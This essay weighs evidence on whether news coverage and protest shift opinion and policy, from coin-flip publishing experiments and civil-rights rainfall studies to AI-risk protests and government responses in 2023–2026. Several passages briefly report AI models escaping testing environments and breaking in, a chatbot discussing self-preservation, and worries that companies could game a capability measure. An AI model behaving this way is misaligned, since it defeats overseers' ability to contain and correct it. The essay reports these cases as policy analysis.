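The best evidence on how ordinary news coverage affects its audience comes from other movements, because the polls and experiments on AI leave this unclear. Researchers could learn more by publishing real articles in news outlets at random times, so that other events couldn't explain a change in the audience. But editors rarely let outsiders decide when stories run, and nobody seems to have tried this with stories about AI. Nor does anyone seem to have found a chance event, such as bad weather or a coincidence of timing, that affected enough AI protests to study.

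### Stories published on a coin flip

For *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) spent nearly five years persuading news outlets to choose by coin flip when they would publish. Forty-eight mostly small outlets took part, 33 of them in the main experiment. The participants included The Nation, Ms. Magazine and Truthout, so the sample leaned heavily left.

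For each round, two to five outlets agreed on a subject within one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate or jobs, and each wrote roughly one article on it. The researchers chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected little other news about that policy area, then flipped a coin to decide which week the articles would run. The articles couldn't cover breaking news, because they had to be worth publishing in either week. In the chosen week, the outlets published and promoted them as they normally would, usually starting on a Tuesday. In the other week, they tried to publish no more than usual on the subject.

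King and colleagues ran 35 of these rounds between October 2014 and March 2016. They counted Twitter posts about the whole policy area, so for articles about one kind of pollution, they might count posts about water quality in general. Posts rose by 19.4 percent on the first day, and the effect had faded to roughly zero by the sixth. In total, there were about 13,166 extra posts. The paper's best-known figure, a 62.7 percent increase, comes from comparing that total with a single average day. Compared with the whole week, the increase was 10.4 percent.

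The extra posts came from more people joining in, about 3,300 of them on the first day, and Democrats and Republicans responded about equally. Opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 points toward the articles' position. This shift may have come from people who already agreed speaking up, rather than from anyone changing their mind.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. King and colleagues kept adding rounds until the result passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a rough confidence interval runs from about zero to twice their estimate. King's page for the study also lists a 2025 paper titled *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, which is another reason to treat the 2017 figures with caution.

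Elliot Callender's hunger strike produced a similar cluster of stories, with Tom's Hardware, TechSpot and Gizmodo all covering it within about a day. If King and colleagues' result applies to AI, those articles could have started a few days of extra discussion, but they probably didn't raise all discussion of AI by 10 percent. The researchers chose quiet weeks, whereas Callender began four days after the largest stock offering on record. If people were already posting about AI a million times a day, 13,166 more posts over six days would have added only 0.2 percent. We don't know whether the effect grows with the amount of existing discussion.

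A single large outlet might have more effect than several small ones. King and colleagues found that discussion of water quality rose by more than 300 percent in one day after a New York Times story about fracking and drinking water. But they had searched for surprising stories published on quiet days, and the timing of this one was not randomized.

Technology sites could repeat the experiment with features on AI safety that aren't tied to the news. Surveying people as well as counting posts would help, because a rise in posting doesn't show that the public thinks an issue is more important.

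### Civil rights protests and the weather

Protests are even harder to randomize than articles. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) compared Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 in which protesters used violence with those in which they didn't.

Newspapers described violent and nonviolent protests differently. In 3,213 articles about 500 randomly chosen protests, the word "march" was about two and a half times as common when the protesters had been nonviolent, and "shot" was about three times as common when they had been violent. Violence by protesters brought more articles, longer articles and more prominent placement in the New York Times, but the articles tended to be about riots. When police attacked peaceful protesters, reporters kept writing about rights. Civil rights leaders understood this and chose Birmingham and Selma partly because they expected the local police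 to lose their tempers in front of cameras.

The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5 percent in December 1962 to 48 percent in mid-1963, then fell almost as fast. By August 1967, 41 percent named crime, riots or related problems. Wasow found that the amount of nonviolent protest on one day helped predict the next day's front-page headlines and congressional speeches about civil rights, even after he accounted for earlier headlines and speeches. This pattern is consistent with protesters setting the agenda, though they may also have timed their actions to coincide with debates they knew were coming.

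In mostly white counties within 100 miles of a nonviolent protest, the Democratic share of the presidential vote was also about 1.6 points higher than in similar counties farther away. Near violent protests, it was 2.2 to 5.4 points lower. But violence may have broken out in places where white voters were already abandoning the Democrats.

To deal with this, Wasow used the rain in April 1968. Violent protests broke out in many cities after the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. on April 4. Fewer people go out to protest in the rain, and rain in April has no obvious way of changing a vote in November except by preventing a protest. Rain therefore works a little like the coin in the newspaper experiment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of dry counties had violence nearby but only 40 percent of rainy ones did, and that Democrats did 1.2 points better in the rainy counties.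 If the violence explains the whole difference, its effect on a county is:

1.2 / (0.60 − 0.40) = 6 points

In a more elaborate version of this calculation, Wasow found that violent protest reduced the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points in counties that were at least 90 percent white. As a check, he repeated the calculation with rain from before the assassination and from later in April, when there were few protests to prevent. Rain in those periods was not clearly related to the vote.

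The check is reassuring, but the estimate based on rain is suspiciously large. When Wasow directly compared counties near the April violence with similar ones farther away, the Democrats' loss was only 1.6 to 1.8 points. The direct comparison may miss much of the effect, or rain may be related to the vote in some way other than through the violence. Neighboring counties also get the same rain, so a thousand counties provide far fewer than a thousand independent tests.

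Rainfall also can't be used to measure the effect of peaceful protests, because there were too few that month to study. It can't show that the riots' effect came through news coverage either, because Wasow had no county-level record of 1960s coverage, and some voters within 100 miles of a riot could have heard about it from relatives or driven past the damage.

Other riots have had different effects. Enos, Kaufman and Sands, whose work Wasow discusses, found that violent protest in Los Angeles increased support for some education ballot measures. Ryan Enos told the journalist Daniela Blei that people should be cautious about drawing lessons from the 1960s, when racial politics were very different and riots were far more destructive than today's.

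### Who loses support when protesters are disruptive

AI protesters have been overwhelmingly nonviolent, so research on blockades and vandalism is more relevant to them than research on riots. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which participants read about protesters who used either moderate tactics or more extreme ones, such as blocking highways. The extreme tactics reduced support for the movement and, in five of the six experiments, for its cause. Participants tended to think these tactics were immoral and so identified less with the protesters. Their prior views on the issue made little difference. The dilemma, Kovacheff told the Stanford Social Innovation Review, is that extreme protests also attract more coverage.

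James Ozden, the founder of Social Change Lab, objects that the experiments remove this advantage because every participant reads about a protest, whereas most people never hear of a moderate one. Suppose a march reaches 1 million people and wins over 2 percent of them, while a blockade reaches 10 million and wins over 0.5 percent. The march gains 20,000 supporters and the blockade gains 50,000. But if the blockade instead puts off 0.5 percent of the people who hear about it, the extra coverage loses the cause 50,000 supporters.

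The preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* suggests that disruptive protests don't win support from the people who see them. Compared with a control group, people who read about blockades and damaged infrastructure were less supportive of the activists, less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax.

Disruptive protesters might still help moderate groups in their movement by making them look reasonable in comparison, which is called a positive radical flank effect. In a negative radical flank effect, the moderates suffer by association. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both possibilities in two experiments with 2,772 people. Participants first read about an activist group whose tactics and aims varied, then about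 a moderate group whose description stayed the same.

In the experiment on climate activism, average support for the moderate group was 69.3 when people had first read about another group marching peacefully, and 73.2 when that group had damaged property and thrown stones at cars, a small gain of about a seventh of a standard deviation. In the experiment on animal rights, radical tactics by the first group raised support for the moderates by 0.24 points and lowered support for the first group itself by 0.95. Radical aims made little difference to support for the moderates in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that reading about the two groups in quick succession probably made the contrast stronger.

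*Extreme Protest Tactics* found no radical flank effect, so surveys taken around a real protest are useful. In November 2022, activists from Just Stop Oil, which opposed new oil and gas licenses, climbed gantries over the M25 motorway around London and stopped traffic for several days. Social Change Lab had YouGov survey 1,415 people just before and just after the protest. Ostarek and colleagues published the research in Nature Sustainability in 2024. Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for disruptive climate protest, reports in its *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) that support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4 to 53.7 percent. In Social Change Lab's own report, however, those figures measure support for the group's goals, while support for the group itself rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent.

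The United Nations climate conference COP27 took place during the same fortnight and could have caused either rise. Comparing respondents with each other provides better evidence. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, but not of climate policies. Social Change Lab argues that publicity from the conference would have raised support for the policies too. This is reasonable, but people who paid more attention to environmental news at the time could have learned more about both groups without one group affecting their opinion of the other.

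| Study | The disruptive protesters | A moderate group | The cause or policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | Lost support | Not reported | Lost support in five of six experiments |
| Simpson and colleagues | Lost support | Gained | No change found |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics* | Lost support | No gain | Lost support |
| Social Change Lab, M25 survey | Not reported | Gained | No clear link |

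The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Disruptive protesters lost support in every study in the table that reported it, but moderates could still have gained support. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two more studies, by Nylund and colleagues, in which disruption turned people against the activists but not against the wider movement or climate action.

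The studies still disagree about the effects on moderate groups and on policy, even when they measure the same thing. The severity of the tactics doesn't obviously explain the disagreement, because the activists in Simpson and colleagues' climate experiment threw stones and moderates still gained support. Most likely, any effect on a moderate group or a policy is small and depends on details such as what else people have just read.

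### Three years of Just Stop Oil

Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, examined British newspapers and polls from 2022 to 2025. A short survey can't show the effects of a disruptive group staying in the news for that long. Just Stop Oil got more coverage than Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth or Extinction Rebellion, although its protests were small.

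Very little of this attention went to the group's demand. Only about 14 percent of the articles mentioned oil and gas licenses. In a July 2023 online survey of 250 people, 83 percent had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could say roughly what it wanted. Even the Guardian, which was sympathetic, stated the demand clearly in 19 of its 27 articles about the group in April 2022 but in only 2 of 34 in June 2023.

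Articles about oil and gas licenses increased from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 that August, following a surge of articles about Just Stop Oil. The protests may have put licensing on the agenda, although politicians were also arguing about it that summer. Support for a ban on new licenses fell while the issue was in the news, mostly among Conservative voters, but had recovered by February 2025. Berglund and colleagues think the Conservative government's arguments about energy security influenced these voters more than the protests did, which is plausible because so few people knew what the protesters were demanding.

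### Small protests against modified crops

AI campaigners have a more encouraging precedent in the European protests against genetically modified crops. In the mid-1980s, few Europeans knew what the technology was. In the late 1990s, small groups got wide coverage by dressing as superheroes to occupy the headquarters of the seed company Monsanto and by protesting naked at the World Food Summit. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to the crops rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. Supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their products. In June 1999, five countries refused to approve any new modified crops, and Europe entered a de facto moratorium on approvals.

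Unrelated news and favorable conditions helped the protests a lot. In March 1996, the month modified crops arrived in Europe, the British government announced that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, which gave Europeans good reason to distrust official assurances about food. News of Dolly the cloned sheep the following February made genetic science seem stranger. The crops also offered shoppers almost no benefit, so people gave up little by opposing them. Green parties were in several governments, and individual countries could ban crops or block approvals without waiting for the rest of Europe.

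Any of these could have mattered more than the superheroes. Comparing countries could help show whether opposition rose soonest where the protests got the most coverage or where people were most worried about beef. Drawing lessons from this case also requires looking for small, colorful campaigns that got coverage and changed nothing.

### What carries over to AI

The crops campaign and Just Stop Oil suggest that protests can get wide coverage even with low turnout. Wasow's results come from a mass movement, so they are harder to apply to groups as small as PauseAI. More than 750 Black-led protests turned violent in that period, and Wasow cautions that a smaller number might have had a different effect or none.

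A radical flank effect probably requires people to know about both groups and tell them apart. After the M25 protests, 92 percent of British respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. Stop AI and PauseAI are much less well known. If the effect did occur, Stop AI's blockades would be more likely than its demand for a permanent ban to make PauseAI look moderate, since tactics mattered more than aims in the experiments. But Simpson and colleagues warn that opponents can cancel or reverse the effect by treating the two groups as one. PauseAI US faced a similar problem with reporters' questions after the attack on Sam Altman's home.

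Civil rights protesters also benefited because the voters they persuaded could support the Democrats, who had become the party of civil rights. Americans frightened by AI have no such obvious choice, because Bernie Sanders wants a pause and Steve Bannon has signed a call to ban superintelligence. This could change if liberals keep growing more worried than conservatives. A clear ally would give protesters more influence over elections, but it would also give the other party a reason to attack them. British Conservatives called Labour the "political wing" of Just Stop Oil, and it was Conservative voters who turned against a ban on licenses.

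The lack of a visible victim may be a bigger problem. Television viewers in the 1960s could see police attacking the people whose rights were at stake. Nobody can film people killed by a future AI, and the four arrests outside Anthropic's office don't compare to the police violence at Selma. The press can photograph a hunger striker, but he chose to suffer. Workers who have lost their jobs to AI would be more sympathetic, though coverage of them might build support for protecting jobs rather than for a pause in AI development.

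Disagreement among experts probably makes AI protests less persuasive, because it gives reporters good reason to quote someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated. But expert agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for a campaign to win. Europe stopped approving new genetically modified crops even though most scientists considered the approved ones safe to eat. Climate science supported Just Stop Oil's case, yet the group hardly changed opinion on oil and gas licenses.

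## Whether coverage has changed policy on frontier AI

Governments answered the warnings of 2023 and 2026 with hearings, executive orders, a summit and a few laws. Several of these came within days or weeks of heavy news coverage, but that timing alone doesn't show that the coverage caused them.

### Two tests for a cause

Suppose a governor signs an order on AI safety ten days after the evening news leads with a story about human extinction. If the coverage caused the order, the governor must have known about the coverage and acted after it. Political scientists who use process tracing call this a hoop test. Failing it seriously weakens an explanation, but passing adds little support here, since governors know about most of what leads the evening news.

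A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be hard to explain if the coverage hadn't mattered, such as a private memo in which an aide urges the governor to sign a bill this week because of last night's broadcast. Few offices write such memos and fewer release them, so failing to find one is only weak evidence that the coverage had no effect.

Invented numbers show how differently the two tests work. Start by giving the coverage an even chance of having mattered. Suppose officials act afterwards and know of the news in 95 percent of cases where coverage mattered, and in 70 percent of cases where it didn't. Finding both raises the probability only slightly:

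0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 0.58

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if coverage mattered | Chance of finding it if coverage didn't matter | Probability that coverage mattered, if found | Probability that coverage mattered, if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials acted afterwards and knew of the coverage | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |
| A private record shows that coverage moved them | 20% | 2% | 91% | 45% |

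Researchers also have to decide what counts as a political response. In 2006, Stefaan Walgrave and Peter Van Aelst reviewed studies of how the media affect political agendas and found contradictory results, partly because the studies had measured different things. Speeches, parliamentary questions and hearings are largely symbolic. Politicians can produce them with little effort while a story is still in the news, so these responses tend to follow coverage closely. Coverage has less effect on laws and budgets, which take votes, money and months of drafting.

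### The warnings of 2023

The US Senate's response was mostly symbolic. On May 16, 2023, two weeks after Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google made headlines, a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, and the pause letter came up. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read Altman a sentence Altman had written years earlier, which called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal was in a position to act on that warning, but he suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs.

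More hearings followed, along with a series of closed forums for senators, including one on "doomsday scenarios", but Congress passed no general law on frontier AI.

Stanford University's AI Index counted 2,175 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 49 countries in 2023, up from 1,247 the year before. The count covers all AI issues, and nobody seems to have published a comparable series for extinction or superintelligence. A researcher could build one fairly easily from the Congressional Record and Hansard, the official record of UK parliamentary debates.

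President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was more substantial, requiring developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. The order passes the hoop test, but the White House had published principles for AI a year earlier, before ChatGPT was released, and Biden had been meeting company leaders and researchers since the spring. The most vivid evidence of what moved him comes from his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, who told the Associated Press that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* movie with an AI villain at Camp David and come away with more to worry about. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

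There is some evidence that press coverage influenced the British summit at Bletchley Park. Soon after the extinction statement of May 30, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that people would be concerned by reports comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and that he wanted to reassure them. He announced the summit about a week later. But he was speaking to reporters, and he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before the statement came out. His government had also already promised £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models. The coverage may have affected the timing of the announcement or how he described the summit more than the decision to hold it.

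At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union signed a non-binding declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute with staff and a budget. In 2024 the Labour Party won power promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but by early 2026 it had not introduced a bill.

### How California got a frontier AI law

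California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is a useful case because it has legal force and its sponsors left extensive records. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and bars them from punishing employees who report serious dangers. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in models they use internally. Developers and the public can report critical safety incidents to the same office.

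The law grew out of state senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety testing and a way to shut models down. The bill became a national story in the summer of 2024. Hinton and Elon Musk supported it, while OpenAI and Meta opposed it. Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". On the same day, he announced expert advisers, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (Governor of California, 2024). He also signed a narrower bill requiring the Office of Emergency Services to study AI threats to infrastructure, including ones that could cause mass casualties.

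The advisers finished their report in June 2025, and the Governor of California (2025) presented it as a guide to safe and responsible AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) drew on research, historical cases and simulations, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and took no position on any particular bill. Wiener then rewrote SB 53 to carry out the report's recommendations. When Newsom signed the bill, he said California could protect its communities while letting its AI industry thrive.

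The sponsors and the governor cited experts and the health of the industry as their reasons, not the news. Expert advice also explains the timing better than coverage does. A year of loud argument in the press ended in a veto, while SB 53, which seems to have drawn less attention, became law. The hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind began in September 2025, when the legislature was about to hold its final votes and the sponsors had already settled most of the text.

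Coverage could still have mattered earlier. Without the public fight over SB 1047, Newsom might never have asked for a report. But one of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organized the 2023 extinction statement, and it could have taken the idea directly to Wiener even if no newspaper had printed the statement.

### Responses from September to December 2026

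Officials and companies produced far more responses in the autumn of 2026 than in 2023, but most of them bound no one.

| Date | Who acted | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 13–14 | President Trump | Slowdown in AI development | Refused |
| September 18 | California's governor | Order telling agencies to recommend new safety rules | In force |
| September 29 | Trump and six companies | Accord on internal controls and outside audits | Signed, voluntary |
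| October 5 | New York City Council | Oversight hearing | Held; several bills under consideration |
| November 10 | New York's governor | State research center on AI safety | Announced |
| November 18 | California's government | Mandatory standards, shutdown powers, cap on self-improvement | Proposed |
| November 23 | National Governors Association | Principles for federal and state rules | Published, not binding |
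| November 30 | OpenAI | Agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability | Proposed |

### The White House and Congress

Trump rejected a slowdown two days after Dario Amodei, Altman and Musk asked for one. He told reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he blamed "negative forces" for claims about things that wouldn't happen. Trump had obviously heard about the danger, since he called it a hoax, so officials can know of heavy coverage and still refuse to take the action it seems to support.

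Trump's main stated reason for rejecting a slowdown was competition with China. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, adds that Trump and his allies thought the company leaders were exaggerating or serving their own interests. Politicians sometimes use a foreign rival to justify decisions they made for other reasons, but Trump's position predates the September coverage. In December 2025, two months after a well-publicized call by Hinton, Prince Harry and others for a ban on superintelligence, he issued an order against state AI laws. The Governor of California (2025), in *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation*, attacked the order as an attempt to override protections for the public.

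The September 29 accord is the best candidate for a White House action influenced by press coverage. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the meeting that produced it as an attempt to address Americans' fears. The signatories agreed to introduce internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a committee of each company's board review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says it may one day "make sense to codify these steps".

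Trump probably would not have called this meeting in a month when nobody was talking about AI risk. But the coverage seems to have produced a ceremony more than a change of policy. Earlier the same day, Trump had promised never to stifle the technology or support calls for guardrails. Rugaber and colleagues note that companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Amodei, who signed, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion."

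The week before, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, the only new arrangement with a foreign government. Trump then played down further cooperation, asking why he would want to do anything while America was ahead.

Sloan (2026), in *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders held a briefing and Senator Josh Hawley began an investigation of OpenAI. Congress then left Washington until after the midterm elections without passing any legislation.

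### The states

Governors moved faster. According to Sloan, by October 1 those of Maryland, California, Illinois, Oregon and Virginia had all issued orders or taken other steps within a month. *Governors take major actions on AI* (Teale, 2026) shows that California's order dealt with oversight of AI, while Virginia's tightened standards for data centers, which voters were already angry about. The five governors' actions should therefore not all be counted as responses to warnings about extinction.

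States had also acted on frontier AI before September. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026, found states trying a variety of approaches. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the RAISE Act, a law similar to SB 53, in December 2025. Her announcement on September 21 of the first full-time hire for its oversight office was therefore a step in carrying out a law that was already nine months old. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that she also suggested the state might require a "kill switch", which was a better sign that the September news had affected her plans. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reports that in November she set up a research center to study whether AI systems are secure and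 whether people can manipulate them.

The strongest evidence that a politician changed his mind comes from California. On September 18, ten days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to require outside evaluation of models, independent checks on safety frameworks and a kill switch. Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill with a similar shutdown requirement. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, attributes his "change of tune" to growing public alarm and mentions Coxon's resignation and the break-ins by AI models.

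This is a reporter's judgment of Newsom's motives, and the break-ins could have been enough to move him without Coxon. His wait from July until the middle of September may count against that, but Kuang also says he had been trying to respond to the break-ins for weeks. A researcher could request drafts of the order under California's public records law. A draft from August with a kill switch in it would suggest that Newsom was already planning to act before Coxon resigned. If the first draft dates from the week of the network newscasts, coverage becomes a much better explanation.

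Two laws that Newsom had recently signed show why drafting dates matter. SB 813 sets up a system of independent organizations to assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, and California's legislature has to finish passing ordinary bills by August 31 in election years. The September coverage therefore can't explain why they passed, although the signing dates alone might lead someone to credit Coxon. The coverage may still have made the bills harder to veto.

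Newsom's agencies then took private advice. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) names four advisers, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University. Hadfield had proposed government-licensed private regulators for AI by 2019, so at least one of the state's main ideas is much older than the coverage. Experts have more influence than coverage over which policy a government finds, though coverage may help determine when it starts looking.

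The resulting recommendations went well beyond SB 53. The state would set safety standards itself, could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could cap recursive self-improvement. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) cites as reasons growing concern about self-improvement and "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments. Protesters had demanded action on self-improvement, but so had researchers inside the companies, and the announcement credits neither group.

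None of this is law yet. On December 1, Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that he would issue another order the following week so agencies could prepare, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). He also has a personal reason to lead on AI, since he is likely to run for president in 2028 and can contrast himself with Trump on the issue.

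The National Governors Association was more cautious. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘Humans must stay in control’* that the association asked for federal rules on national risks while states protect consumers, workers and children. This would leave the risk of extinction mostly to the federal government, which had done the least about it.

### The New York City hearing

The link between publicity and an official response is clearest in New York City. The City Council invited Coxon, Alex Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo to testify on October 5. Julie Menin, the Council's speaker, said beforehand that "whistleblowers are why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). Coxon was little known until September, and the Council probably would not have invited him if his warning had not spread so widely.

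The publicity also seems to have shaped the questions the companies faced. Menin asked each one to "quantify the risk" of the worst catastrophe, much as reporters had done since Evan Hubinger put a number on it. Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that none of the four companies there could. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said it didn't matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 percent, because all were unacceptable. Izaguirre (2026) reports in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* that Menin called this "flippant at best".

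Jumaane Williams, New York City's elected watchdog, the Public Advocate, had learned about the danger in another way. A statement from his office says he cited a conversation with Anthropic's chatbot Claude about how far AI might go to preserve itself (NYC Public Advocate, 2026). He then asked the companies which safeguard they would oppose most strongly, apparently thinking it might be the one to adopt.

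A hearing is largely symbolic, and a city has little power over models that companies build in California and sell worldwide. But the Council was also considering bills that would require companies to disclose information about their AI tools, require third-party approval for AI systems in the city, and give whistleblowers a share of fines. The whistleblower bill would reward people in Coxon's position. If council members drafted it after September 8, that would be good evidence that his publicity influenced it, but if they drafted it earlier, the hearing may only have given them a famous witness for a bill they already wanted.

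### What the companies offered

Amodei had been warning about AI for years before he called for a slowdown, so Coxon probably didn't persuade him of the danger. The coverage may have made it easier for him to ask competitors to slow down, or riskier to stay silent while his employees publicly agreed with Coxon.

OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on September 28, the day before the White House meeting. Altman said the company was pacing its progress so that people wouldn't have "a bunch of anxiety". He was thinking about public opinion, but the company could also have stopped the rollout because a test went badly.

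On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures on December 4 and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that companies could easily game the measure. The proposal came almost twelve weeks after Coxon resigned, and so much else had happened by then that its timing is weak evidence of what caused it. It resembles Stop The AI Race's demand for a conditional pause, but many researchers had proposed conditional limits before that group existed.

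### Access is not influence

Meetings with politicians are achievements, as protest groups often say, but they don't show that anyone changed a decision. PauseAI UK's best-known success is an August 2025 open letter, signed by 63 British politicians, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. TIME magazine broke the story and established that Google had not let Britain's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro.

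The sequence is promising evidence of influence, because Google did what the letter had criticized it for not doing. But Google may have decided to share the next model before the letter appeared, or after a private request from the institute. Emails between Google and the institute could show when and why it decided.

Several of the politicians who signed later spoke in a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025. PauseAI UK says it proposed the debate, sent every member of Parliament a memo and drafted some of the speeches. If members read out its words, the group influenced what they said, though debates of this kind don't change the law. Its proposed amendment to a cybersecurity bill will be a better test of its influence on policy. The amendment would send the AI Security Institute reports of cyberattacks that use AI in new ways. If Parliament adopts such an unusual provision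 in wording close to the group's, the group probably influenced the decision.

PauseAI reached these politicians largely through its own letters, memos and meetings, but it still wants public support. By its account, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with its position at a conference in Brussels in February 2026 but asked for more public support. Her request suggests that even officials who are already convinced may need voters to care before they can act.

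### Lobbying and election money

Lobbying's influence on policy is better documented than that of news coverage. Before SB 53 passed, its sponsors dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the annual revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. According to the legislature's records, they narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. No comparable official record shows that a legislator strengthened it because of a news story.

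Election spending is harder to connect to a particular decision. In August 2025, investors and technology executives, including Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict state regulation of AI. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor safeguards. A legislator who votes against a bill after such spending may have feared the money or may have disliked the bill all along. Researchers face the same problem when they try to connect press coverage to policy decisions.

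Companies don't always get their way, either. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although much of the industry wanted the ban. At the White House lunch on September 29, the heads of Nvidia and SpaceX sat on either side of Trump, but Amodei, who had asked for a slowdown, was also a guest and left with a voluntary accord.
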